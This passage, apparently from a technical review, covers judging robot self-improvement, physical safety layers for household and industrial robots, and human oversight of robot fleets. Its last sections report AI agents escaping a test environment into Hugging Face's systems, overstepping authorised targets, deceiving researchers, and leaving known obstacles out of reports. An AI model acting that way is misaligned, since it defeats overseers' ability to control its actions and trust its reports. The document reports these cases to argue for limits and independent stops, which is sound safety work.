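The detectors did well at identifying which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to predict success. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, but cropping the recording to the part that showed the outcome raised the best score by about two points. The test didn't include the strongest models available in autumn 2026, which might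 do better.

To see what a score of 0.77 could mean in practice, suppose a judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If a share $p$ of attempts truly succeed, then

$$\text{share accepted} = 0.77p + 0.23(1-p), \qquad \text{share of accepted attempts that are real} = \frac{0.77p}{0.77p + 0.23(1-p)}$$

For 100 attempts, this gives:

| True successes | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are real |
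|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 33.8 | 46% |
| 50 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 50.0 | 77% |
| 80 | 61.6 | 4.6 | 66.2 | 93% |

When the policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts about 34, but only 15 of those are real successes. An engineer who trained the next policy on the accepted attempts would be using more failures than successes. The same judge is good enough for many purposes when the policy succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, so a learned judge is least useful early on, when the policy most needs improvement.

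The judge also understates improvement. When true successes rise from 20 to 80, a gain of 60 points, the accepted share rises by only 32 points. Changing the judge can instead overstate improvement. Suppose a more lenient judge recognises 92% of successes but only 62% of failures, which also gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. With 20 true successes, it accepts about 49 attempts instead of 34, so the robot would seem to have improved by 15 points without any change in its behaviour.

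An unchanged judge can also become outdated as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp. At first it mostly misses, so it's enough to check whether the object left the table. A stronger policy may lift the object every time but squeeze hard enough to damage it, and the old check would count that as a success.

Exact rules written in code can be wrong too. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes in OpenRUA, a system for having agents program robots. In about a quarter of those episodes, the success condition contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction hadn't mentioned, so some of the programs marked as failures may have done what the instruction asked.

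The best protection is a check that the learning system can't change, such as the one in ENPIRE, together with a person who reviews a sample of the judge's decisions. The sample should include rejected attempts as well as accepted ones, so that the reviewer can estimate how many successes the judge missed.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People use "the robot improved itself" for several different things. Luo and colleagues separate four claims. The examples here use a robot that keeps missing the same grasp:

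| Claim | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | The robot now makes the grasp more often | The old and new policies on the same test |
| Faster later learning | A recovery it saved helps it learn to grasp another object | Two identical learners, only one of which has the saved recovery |
| A better learning procedure | A new rule for choosing which failures to correct produces better policies | Identical learners trained under the old and new rules |
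| Recursive self-improvement | Writing earlier rules taught the agent to write better rules, and then to improve itself further | The agent with and without what it learned, over two rounds |

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. RECAP clearly improved its robots' behaviour, but engineers chose the training method, which stayed the same throughout. SEAR's libraries are evidence of faster later learning, mostly in simulation. ACCRUE, which carries small neural networks from one task to the next, provides some evidence from physical robots, where it cut training time on later tasks by 31% to 68.5%.

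The third claim has less support. FIERCE found that updating the judge as the policy improved led to better policies than leaving the judge unchanged, but it compared only one training run of each. ENPIRE's second task had no matching run without the written lessons, so nobody knows how much they helped.

The fourth claim is about the *improver*, Luo and colleagues' term for whatever revises the learning procedure, such as a coding agent that writes reward functions. An agent that writes increasingly better reward functions hasn't necessarily become better at writing them, because it may just have had more tries. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver to become better through experience, then use that experience to produce a still better version of itself.

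The review lists 15 robot systems described with this term or a close variant, and finds that none of them establishes the claim. No physical study it covered isolated a gain from recursion. A second survey from October 2026, which Li and colleagues cite, also found no robot work that had demonstrated such a gain with independent verification. In PhysEvo, one of the closest systems, an agent edits its own diagnostic tools as well as the robot's skills. It succeeded in 21 of 25 trials on a real arm, but testing whether editing its own tools contributed would require running the same agent without letting it edit them.

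Software agents have come closer to recursive self-improvement. In HyperAgents, agents designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score was 0.372 when the part of the system that makes revisions could also revise itself, and 0.213 when that part stayed fixed, with five runs of each. In another project, an improved research agent took over improving agents. It scored 0.780, against 0.782 for the version people had designed, a result its developers called inconclusive. So recursive self-improvement may still be possible in robotics, despite the lack of evidence. Testing for it there is much slower because every revision has to be judged through physical attempts.

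### An experiment over two rounds

Luo and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question for one kind of learning problem. Take an agent that writes reward functions and keeps notes on which of its earlier repairs worked. The first round tests whether the notes help:

1. Make two versions of the agent, one with its new notes and one with only the notes it had before those repairs.
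2. Give both the same records of new failures, of a kind that neither has seen, with the same tools and budget.
3. Have each write a new reward function.
4. Train two identical robot policies, one with each reward function, and compare them using a judge that neither agent can change.

If the policy from the agent with the new notes is better, the agent has become a better improver. The second round tests whether it can use what it learned to improve itself:

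1. Give the agent from the first round a new set of repair records and have it revise itself, for example by rewriting its own instructions.
2. Have a copy of the same agent do this from the same records with its acquired notes withheld.
3. Give both revised agents the same new failures, and train a fresh policy with the reward function that each one writes.

Let $J$ be the success rate of the policy that each agent's reward function produces. The experiment supports recursive self-improvement only if both of these hold:

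$$J_{\text{new notes}} > J_{\text{old notes}}$$

$$J_{\text{revised with notes}} > \max\left(J_{\text{new notes}},\; J_{\text{revised without notes}}\right)$$

The second condition requires the revised agent to beat the agent it came from, so a revision that changes nothing can't pass. The revised agent also has to beat the agent revised without the notes, so the gain can't come only from having another chance to revise.

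Each repetition requires training four policies on real hardware. At 300 practice attempts per policy, the number FIERCE used, that is about 1,200 attempts, assuming the agents try weaker ideas in simulation first. If an attempt and its reset take three minutes, training takes 60 hours of robot time, which one ENPIRE-sized fleet could finish in a day. Testing the policies would take longer, and the team would have to repeat the whole experiment several times, and with other kinds of failure, to rule out luck.

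The design works best when the agent's experience is in notes or code, because researchers can remove those without changing anything else. If the experience is in the weights of a neural network, restoring the old weights also changes the agent doing the revising. Luo and colleagues leave open how to run the second-round control in that case.

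## Preventing physical harm from an agent's commands

Repeated practice on real hardware, like any real job, gives an agent many chances to send a harmful command. Suppose a parent tells a household robot, "Take Mia her soup." The soup has just come off the stove, and Mia is three. Several layers could stop the command before anyone gets burned:

| Layer | What it could catch | What it would miss |
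|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | Hot soup is dangerous for a small child | A child the camera doesn't show |
| Written rules | Any hazard the author thought of | Hazards nobody wrote down |
| A check of the plan | A step that breaks a rule, given the robot's map | Anything missing from the map, or that changes after the check |
| Limits on speed, force and space | A fast swing, a hard push, a step into a forbidden area | The temperature of the soup |
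| A hardware stop | Someone pressing the button or crossing a safety sensor | A danger that triggers neither |

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. If the model and the plan check each miss 10% of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if both depend on the same camera and 5% of hazards are out of its view, together they miss at least 5%. A laser scanner that stops the robot when someone comes close would therefore probably add more protection than a second language model looking at the same image.

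### What language models know about physical danger

A series of tests from Google DeepMind, called ASIMOV, measures the first layer. For the original version, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions from real scenes and hospital injury reports. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which is much smaller but has more carefully checked human labels. It has three parts:

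| Part | Size | Example | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries described in text | 319 scenarios | A three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Which injury is most likely? | The three best models averaged 92.3% |
| Short generated videos | 287 videos | When is the last moment at which someone could prevent the injury? | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second in 56% of videos |
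| Images with a rule about the robot's body | 164 images | Each arm can lift 10 kg, and both together 20 kg. Which objects may the robot lift? | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at naming a hazard than at judging what to do about it. On the text scenarios, the top models scored 74% at judging an action's effect on safety and 66% at judging how severe the remaining risk would be. The models also recognised risks less accurately in videos than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The 92.3% is the least relevant of these scores to the soup example, because the robot there has to recognise the danger from its cameras and then choose an action.

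Reasoning about the robot's own body was harder still. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp for a hand and couldn't lift anything that would swing round in its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all pointed to unsafe places to hold the object. A model that points at nothing can't break a rule, so Jindal and colleagues checked pointing accuracy separately when they trained a robotics model on 200 examples. The model learned to list every object and mark whether each one satisfied the rule before answering. It broke the rules less often than any of the major models, and its pointing accuracy didn't change significantly.

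Newer models do far better on tests of this kind. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans tasks and directs a robot's VLA. (ER stands for "embodied reasoning".) Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, copied out the safety scores from Google's charts:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people, 1-metre test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
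| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

Google chose and ran these tests, so an independent comparison could turn out differently. But two general-purpose models from other companies scored above 90% on safety instructions, which suggests that the best models no longer have the high violation rates seen in 2025. The models detect people less reliably, and even ER 2 got about one case in 14 wrong. Hansen and Xu (2026) claim in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear, but they don't say how many times Google tested this.

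### Recognising a hazard and refusing the command

A model can correctly state that hot soup burns children and still plan to deliver it to a child. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes that show this problem. In SafeAgentBench, which has 450 hazardous tasks, agents refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at perceiving the scene refused almost none. These tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about current models, but they are a good reason to test a model's decisions separately from its knowledge.

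A good safety test also has to measure whether the robot finishes its harmless tasks, because a robot that refused everything would be safe but useless. IS-Bench, another of the reviewed tests, has 388 hazards in 161 household scenarios and checks whether the agent takes precautions in the right order, such as turning off a stove before wiping it. Asking models to reason about safety at each step made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

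The latest ASIMOV test, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests such decisions. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the agent refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. An agent that did well on it might ask Mia's parent whether to let the soup cool first. Google's announcement doesn't include scores on the test.

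*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it measures a model's behaviour under test conditions. A high score doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The same model might direct a small plastic arm in one building and a humanoid in another.

Google also advises against relying on the model alone. Google DeepMind's documentation for the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind warns that an earlier model's ability to stop when people enter its working area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

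### Written rules and plan checks

Written rules give a model more definite guidance than its own judgement. People wrote the rules for Google's AutoRT, while Sermanet and colleagues used a program to generate rules from images and injury reports and then amend them to cover exceptions. A model following the best set of generated rules agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time.

A rule in ordinary language also has the drawback that a model has to interpret it every time. A conventional program can check the rule exactly if someone first translates it into *temporal logic*, a notation for what must be true over time. It uses $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every step", $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some step" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". The rule "never carry anything hot near a child" becomes

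$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{carrying hot} \wedge \text{near child})$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". Similarly, "don't leave the kitchen until the lid is on the bowl" becomes $\neg\,\text{leave kitchen}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{lid on}$. The program then goes through the plan one step at a time:

| Step | Carrying something hot | Near a child | First rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the stove | No | No | Kept |
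| Pick up the soup | Yes | No | Kept |
| Walk to Mia | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| Put the soup in front of her | No, once it lets go | Yes | Kept |

The program rejects the plan at the third step and reports the reason, so the agent can propose something else. The last row shows a flaw in the rule. The soup is most dangerous when it is in front of Mia, but the rule covers only what the robot is carrying. It would allow the robot to push the bowl to her on a trolley. A better rule would keep hot things out of a child's reach, however they got there.

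Li and colleagues group RoboGuard with checks that can take the place of physical trials. It uses a separate language model for the translation, which combines general safety rules with the robot's map of its surroundings to write formulas for that place. A conventional program then compares the agent's plan with the formulas and resolves any conflict in favour of safety. The comparison is exact, but the result depends on the accuracy of the map and the translation. If the map doesn't show Mia, "near child" is false at every step and the dangerous plan passes. The plan also passes if Mia is in the garden during the check. If she then comes in while the robot is walking, the program can detect the danger only if it keeps checking as the robot works.

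Preventing harm is harder when an agent writes a control program, because the program may behave differently whenever its sensor readings change. One solution is to test the program before it reaches a robot. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi (2026) had one language model write a program to steer a wheeled robot to a goal without hitting anything. Software tests ran the program in simulation, and a second model used the failures to repair the code or rewrite the instructions.

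Each of five models had five runs on a flat map. GPT-5.2's first program passed all the tests in two runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's in three and GPT-4o's in none. With repairs, every run produced a program that passed, after at most five attempts for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 and at most 15 for GPT-4o. So testing caught many bad programs that would otherwise have gone straight to the robot. But the obstacles in the tests never moved, so a robot running a program that passed could still hit a child who runs across its path.

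### Why the stop can't wait for the model

When somebody walks towards a moving robot, the robot has to stop before they meet. Engineers calculate a *protective distance*, and the robot must begin its stop as soon as the gap between them falls below it. In a simplified form,

$$d = v_p\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b + m$$

Here $v_p$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the time the system takes to react and $t_s$ the time the robot takes to stop. The person keeps walking during both periods. The robot moves at full speed while the system reacts, then travels the braking distance $b$. The margin $m$ allows for measurement errors.

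This is a shortened version of the calculation in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates that specification's requirements. The full calculation replaces the single margin with separate allowances for how far someone can reach in before a sensor detects them, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure a person's speed, the calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second.

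Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, with a margin of 0.1 metres:

$$d = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.99 \text{ metres}$$

If the system instead sends an image to a language model and waits five seconds for the answer, the reaction time rises from 0.1 to 5 seconds:

$$d = 1.6 \times 5.3 + 1 \times 5 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 13.73 \text{ metres}$$

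The robot would have to begin stopping when Mia was nearly 14 metres away, which is impossible in an ordinary kitchen. Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to that distance, so the emergency stop has to run on a fast sensor and a simple circuit, without waiting for the model's output.

Faster models will shrink this distance but may not solve the problem. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second, so the model could miss a person who steps into view just after one image until the next arrives. Even if the model then answered instantly, the worst-case reaction time would be one second and the protective distance 3.33 metres. When a person is 1 metre away, as in Google's proximity test, this robot has only about a tenth of a second to react, so a model could get every case in that test right and still be too slow to prevent a collision.

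A language model can help earlier, though, by lowering the robot's speed limit if it detects toys on the floor, before any child appears. Halving the speed to 0.5 metres a second, with the same braking strength, cuts the stopping time to 0.15 seconds and the protective distance to about 0.59 metres. It also reduces the energy of an impact by three-quarters, since kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. A sensible harness would let the agent tighten such limits but never loosen them beyond what an engineer has approved.

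When a robot's job requires contact with people, its control system has to limit how hard it pushes. A robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them, so a rule against contact would make it useless. Force limits work whatever the reason for a bad command, whether the agent misread an image or its program contains a bug. But a slow, gentle movement can still cause harm, for example if the robot hands hot soup to a three-year-old.

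The hardware stop has a different weakness, because stopping isn't always safe. If the robot brakes hard while carrying the soup, the soup may spill on the person the stop was meant to protect. A legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power can make it fall on someone. It may have to lower itself to the floor before the power goes off, which takes longer and so requires more distance from people.

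### Successful attempts that were unsafe

Many robot tests record only whether the robot completed the task. If it hurries past Mia's little brother with a few centimetres to spare and puts the soup on the table, the attempt counts as a success. Training can also encourage near misses. RECAP's reward favours speed, for example, so a short route close to a person gets a higher reward than a longer, safer one unless someone adds a penalty for coming too close.

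*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers still measure progress largely by task success, and that yes-or-no safety questions don't show whether a model understands a hazard well enough to make a safe decision. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences of actions. The sequences matter because steps that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, such as putting a pan on the stove, turning on the heat and leaving the room.

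The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) grades the physical consequences of a test and separately records whether the independent safety mechanisms were working. The highest grade, S5, is for death, severe injury or comparable irreversible harm. S4 covers lesser injuries and damage, as well as cases where someone or something had to step in to prevent imminent harm. The real four-legged robot that people had to stop as it headed for a glass door would probably get an S4, although nothing broke.

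Keeping the two records separate makes the cause easier to find. If a robot often heads towards people and the scanner stops it every time, the scanner works and the agent's commands need fixing. If the robot injures someone even though the scanner and brakes worked as designed, the engineers probably set the protective distance too short or overlooked a hazard. A company that counts only injuries wouldn't notice the faulty commands until the scanner failed.

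Practice on hardware adds risks. A software agent can usually undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version, but as Luo and colleagues point out, restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has broken. Damage can also build up. If a judge accepts a grasp that slowly bends a part, the robot will use that grasp more often.

Rare accidents become likely over a long experiment. If one attempt in 1,000 damages the robot, the roughly 1,200 practice attempts in the two-round test of recursive self-improvement would have about a 70% chance of damaging it at least once ($1 - 0.999^{1200}$). Wear can also make the protective distance too short. If worn brakes increase the robot's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the braking distance grows from 0.15 to 0.2 metres and the required protective distance from 0.99 to 1.2 metres. A system still set to 0.99 metres would start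 braking too late, so engineers have to measure the stopping time again as the robot ages.

### Machinery standards and European law

ISO 10218:2025 has two parts. The first is for companies that make industrial robots, and the second is for those that install them, since a robot that is safe behind a fence may be dangerous beside a packing table. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard covers only industrial use, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a family kitchen.

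Engineers also have to show that each safety function, such as an emergency stop, is reliable enough. Jindal and colleagues refer to ISO 13849, which sorts safety functions into performance levels. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. ER 2's 7% error rate in detecting people is measured per test case, not per hour, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide to treat the model as a replacement for a certified scanner.

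The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding and covers both household and industrial machines. It is due to replace a 2006 directive in January 2027. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part of the machine that the change affects. A substantial modification is a physical or software change that the manufacturer didn't plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures.

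Whether an update to a robot fleet counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the manufacturer planned. If the manufacturer assessed the risks of regular policy updates in advance and fixed the speed and force limits, a new version that folds boxes better would probably not count. If a warehouse owner connects a new agent and raises the speed limit so far that the old fences are too close, the owner could become responsible as a manufacturer. Many updates fall between these cases, changing a robot's behaviour but not its limits, and companies will have to decide whether each one creates a hazard that nobody had assessed.

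The regulation is strictest when machine learning performs a safety function and its behaviour can change. An independent body must assess such a system before it goes on sale. This may apply to a learned model that decides when to stop for a person, but a policy that picks up boxes isn't covered merely because it is learned. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the emergency stop in a separate, simple system that stays the same when the agent's model changes.

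## Human oversight when one agent directs many robots

Robots in a fleet often run the same policy, receive the same updates and get instructions from the same dispatcher or agent, so a fault in any of these can affect all the robots at once. An emergency stop on each robot can prevent a collision, but it doesn't prevent the same error from occurring across the fleet. A large fleet also has far more robots than people to watch them.

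### Failures that affect a whole fleet

Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten robots stop working each day, and more than 20 on one day would be very unusual. If all the breakdowns have one shared cause, no robots break down on 99 days out of 100, on average, and all 1,000 stop on the other day. Both fleets average ten breakdowns a day, but a repair crew that copes easily with the first fleet could not handle 1,000 breakdowns at once in the second.

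Robotaxis provide some well-documented cases. Each company's cars share software and rely on a small staff of remote helpers, although language-model agents don't direct them. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026). The outage stranded passengers for hours (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). China then suspended new permits for such cars, which also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026).

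A shared fault can also stay hidden until a robot meets a particular situation. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after several of its cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

An agent that directs a fleet is another component that all the robots share, so if it misreads one notice about a closed aisle, it could send every robot into that aisle.

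### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose each of 1,000 robots needs a person's help once every 10 hours, for 3 minutes. The average number of operators busy at any moment is

$$1{,}000 \text{ robots} \times \frac{1 \text{ request}}{10 \text{ hours}} \times \frac{3}{60} \text{ hours per request} = 5$$

Five operators would not quite be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and the operators would have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. A few more would solve this on an ordinary day, but would help little if one event made all 1,000 robots ask at once:

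| Operators | Average wait on an ordinary day | Time to clear 1,000 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keeps growing | 10 hours |
| 6 | 1.8 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 100 | Almost none | 30 minutes |

The ordinary waits assume that requests arrive at random and vary in length, averaging 3 minutes. The last column assumes that no new requests arrive while operators clear the queue. With five operators, a robot in the middle of the queue would wait five hours.

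Few companies would pay 100 operators when they normally need six or eight. Letting one answer cover many robots is cheaper. If the robots all request permission to enter an aisle where the lights have failed, an operator can decide once for the whole fleet. But a wrong answer would also apply to every robot, so the operator should have more than three minutes to make such a decision.

The calculation covers only robots that ask for help. The four-legged robot that walked towards a reflection in a glass door didn't ask, because its agent hadn't detected a problem. A person was watching that robot closely, but one person can't watch a thousand robots that closely.

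People also give bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an official US investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. All seven refused to disclose how often people step in, so outsiders can't do the staffing calculation for a real fleet.

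### Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

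The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual level and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

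Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is almost certainly the number of stops, since there were only 829 vehicles.

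Even a few badly placed cars can do harm. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the calls, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*.

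Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right, because the cars waited for confirmation as Waymo had designed them to. Waymo's mistake was keeping a rule that let one event generate more requests than the staff could answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. They respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously. If staffing was similar in December and all 829 cars had asked for help at once, with each request taking three minutes, 70 assistants could have cleared the queue in about 36 minutes by ignoring the rest of the fleet. But a car may reach another dark traffic light a few streets later and ask again, so new requests can keep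 arriving.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. Both changes should help in the next blackout, but a flood or an earthquake may lead to requests that nobody has planned for. The cars may also be unable to send requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

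### Limiting what the agent may do

An agent needs less supervision if it can do less damage. Take the warehouse agent that has to get chilled medicines to bay 4. Its permissions could specify:

| Limit | Permission for this job | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | The 12 robots assigned to deliveries | Taking a robot from another team |
| Objects | Boxes on this order | Moving someone else's boxes to clear a path |
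| Places | The cold store, two aisles and bay 4 | Driving through a closed area |
| Time | Until the lorry leaves | Continuing with an old order the next day |

The fleet manager, or another program that the agent can't edit, has to enforce these limits. Limits that appear only in the agent's written instructions work only if the model follows them.

Robotaxi companies already limit how their human staff can control cars. At Waymo, only the US-based response team may move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. San Francisco officials also expect Waymo to obey geofences (boundaries on a digital map) that keep its cars away from emergencies.

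Some actions deserve a person's approval even when the agent is permitted to take them. But if each of 1,000 robots asks for approval once an hour and each request takes a person a minute, the company needs about 17 people who do nothing else, and they would probably start approving requests without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as destroying stock or giving medicine to a patient, and to let the agent move boxes without asking.

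The person approving an action should also see camera images and sensor readings, because the agent's report may be incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, but it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Updates and records

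A company can limit shared faults by installing each update on a few robots first. Suppose an update makes a robot drop its load once in every 1,000 hours of work. Ten robots working around the clock for a day have only about a 21% chance of revealing the fault. If the company then updates all 1,000 robots, it can expect about 24 dropped loads on the first day. The ten robots would need to work for twelve and a half days to have a 95% chance of dropping a load. Even then, the trial wouldn't reveal how the update behaves in a blackout unless one happened during those days.

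The company also needs to keep the previous version ready to restore quickly. This is harder if the agent runs on another company's computers. As Isola points out, updates to a robot's intelligence could then happen entirely in the cloud. Unless the provider lets the fleet's owner choose a fixed version, a new model could begin directing every robot on the same day without a trial.

When something goes wrong, engineers need a log of each command, the version of the model that issued it, the sensor readings at the time and any approval a person gave. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the log. Nobody can read all of it as it grows, so a program has to look for unusual patterns, as Waymo's new alert does. In UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, the lawyer Everett Lupton says that a person can't follow a software agent that makes many decisions in a short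 time, so companies need access restrictions, detailed logs and automatic shutdown.

### Stopping a fleet without the agent

The fleet's stop command has to reach the robots by a route that doesn't pass through the agent, because a crashed or misbehaving agent could block it. In one common design, each robot listens for a regular signal and stops when the signal ends. The robots will stop even if the control room loses power, but a brief radio fault can also halt them all at once.

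Restarting a stopped fleet also takes time. If someone has to check each of 1,000 robots for three minutes before it moves again, five operators need 10 hours. A good system therefore lets people stop one robot or one area as well as the whole fleet.

The right way to stop depends on the robot:

| Robot | Danger if it simply stops | Safer stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | It can hover only until its battery runs out, and there may be people below | Fly to a landing place chosen in advance, while it has enough charge |
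| Road vehicle | It may block a junction or an ambulance | Pull over away from junctions and entrances |
| Forklift with a raised load | The load may tip, or the forklift may block an exit | Lower the load and leave the exit clear |
| Arm holding a heavy part | The gripper may open if it loses power | Use a gripper that stays closed without power, then put the part down |
| Two robots carrying one object | One may pull the object away from the other | Slow down together and lower it |

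Most of these stops require the robot to sense its surroundings and keep moving for a while, so they need working software on board. Cutting the power is a last resort for when the software has failed or someone is in immediate danger.

Robotaxi companies use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue or loses contact with its helpers. Usually, the car pulls over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the San Francisco stoppages show why the term needs a minimum standard. If stopping in a traffic lane counted, the requirement would do little to protect anyone behind the car.

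A robot that stops safely may still become a hazard later. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge during holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. A plan for stopping a fleet has to include enough energy for the robots to move again, or enough people to move them.

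### Software agents that exceeded their task

Permissions and independent stops matter more if agents sometimes exceed what people have authorised, as several software agents did in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers that would help them pass, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI found no malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach.

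OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, which covers only cybersecurity tasks. The test could also miss rare failures, since a model that oversteps in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without doing so.

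The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but cancelled the release after internal tests. The model had acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. A fleet owner therefore can't assume that a new model will respect limits just because the last one did.

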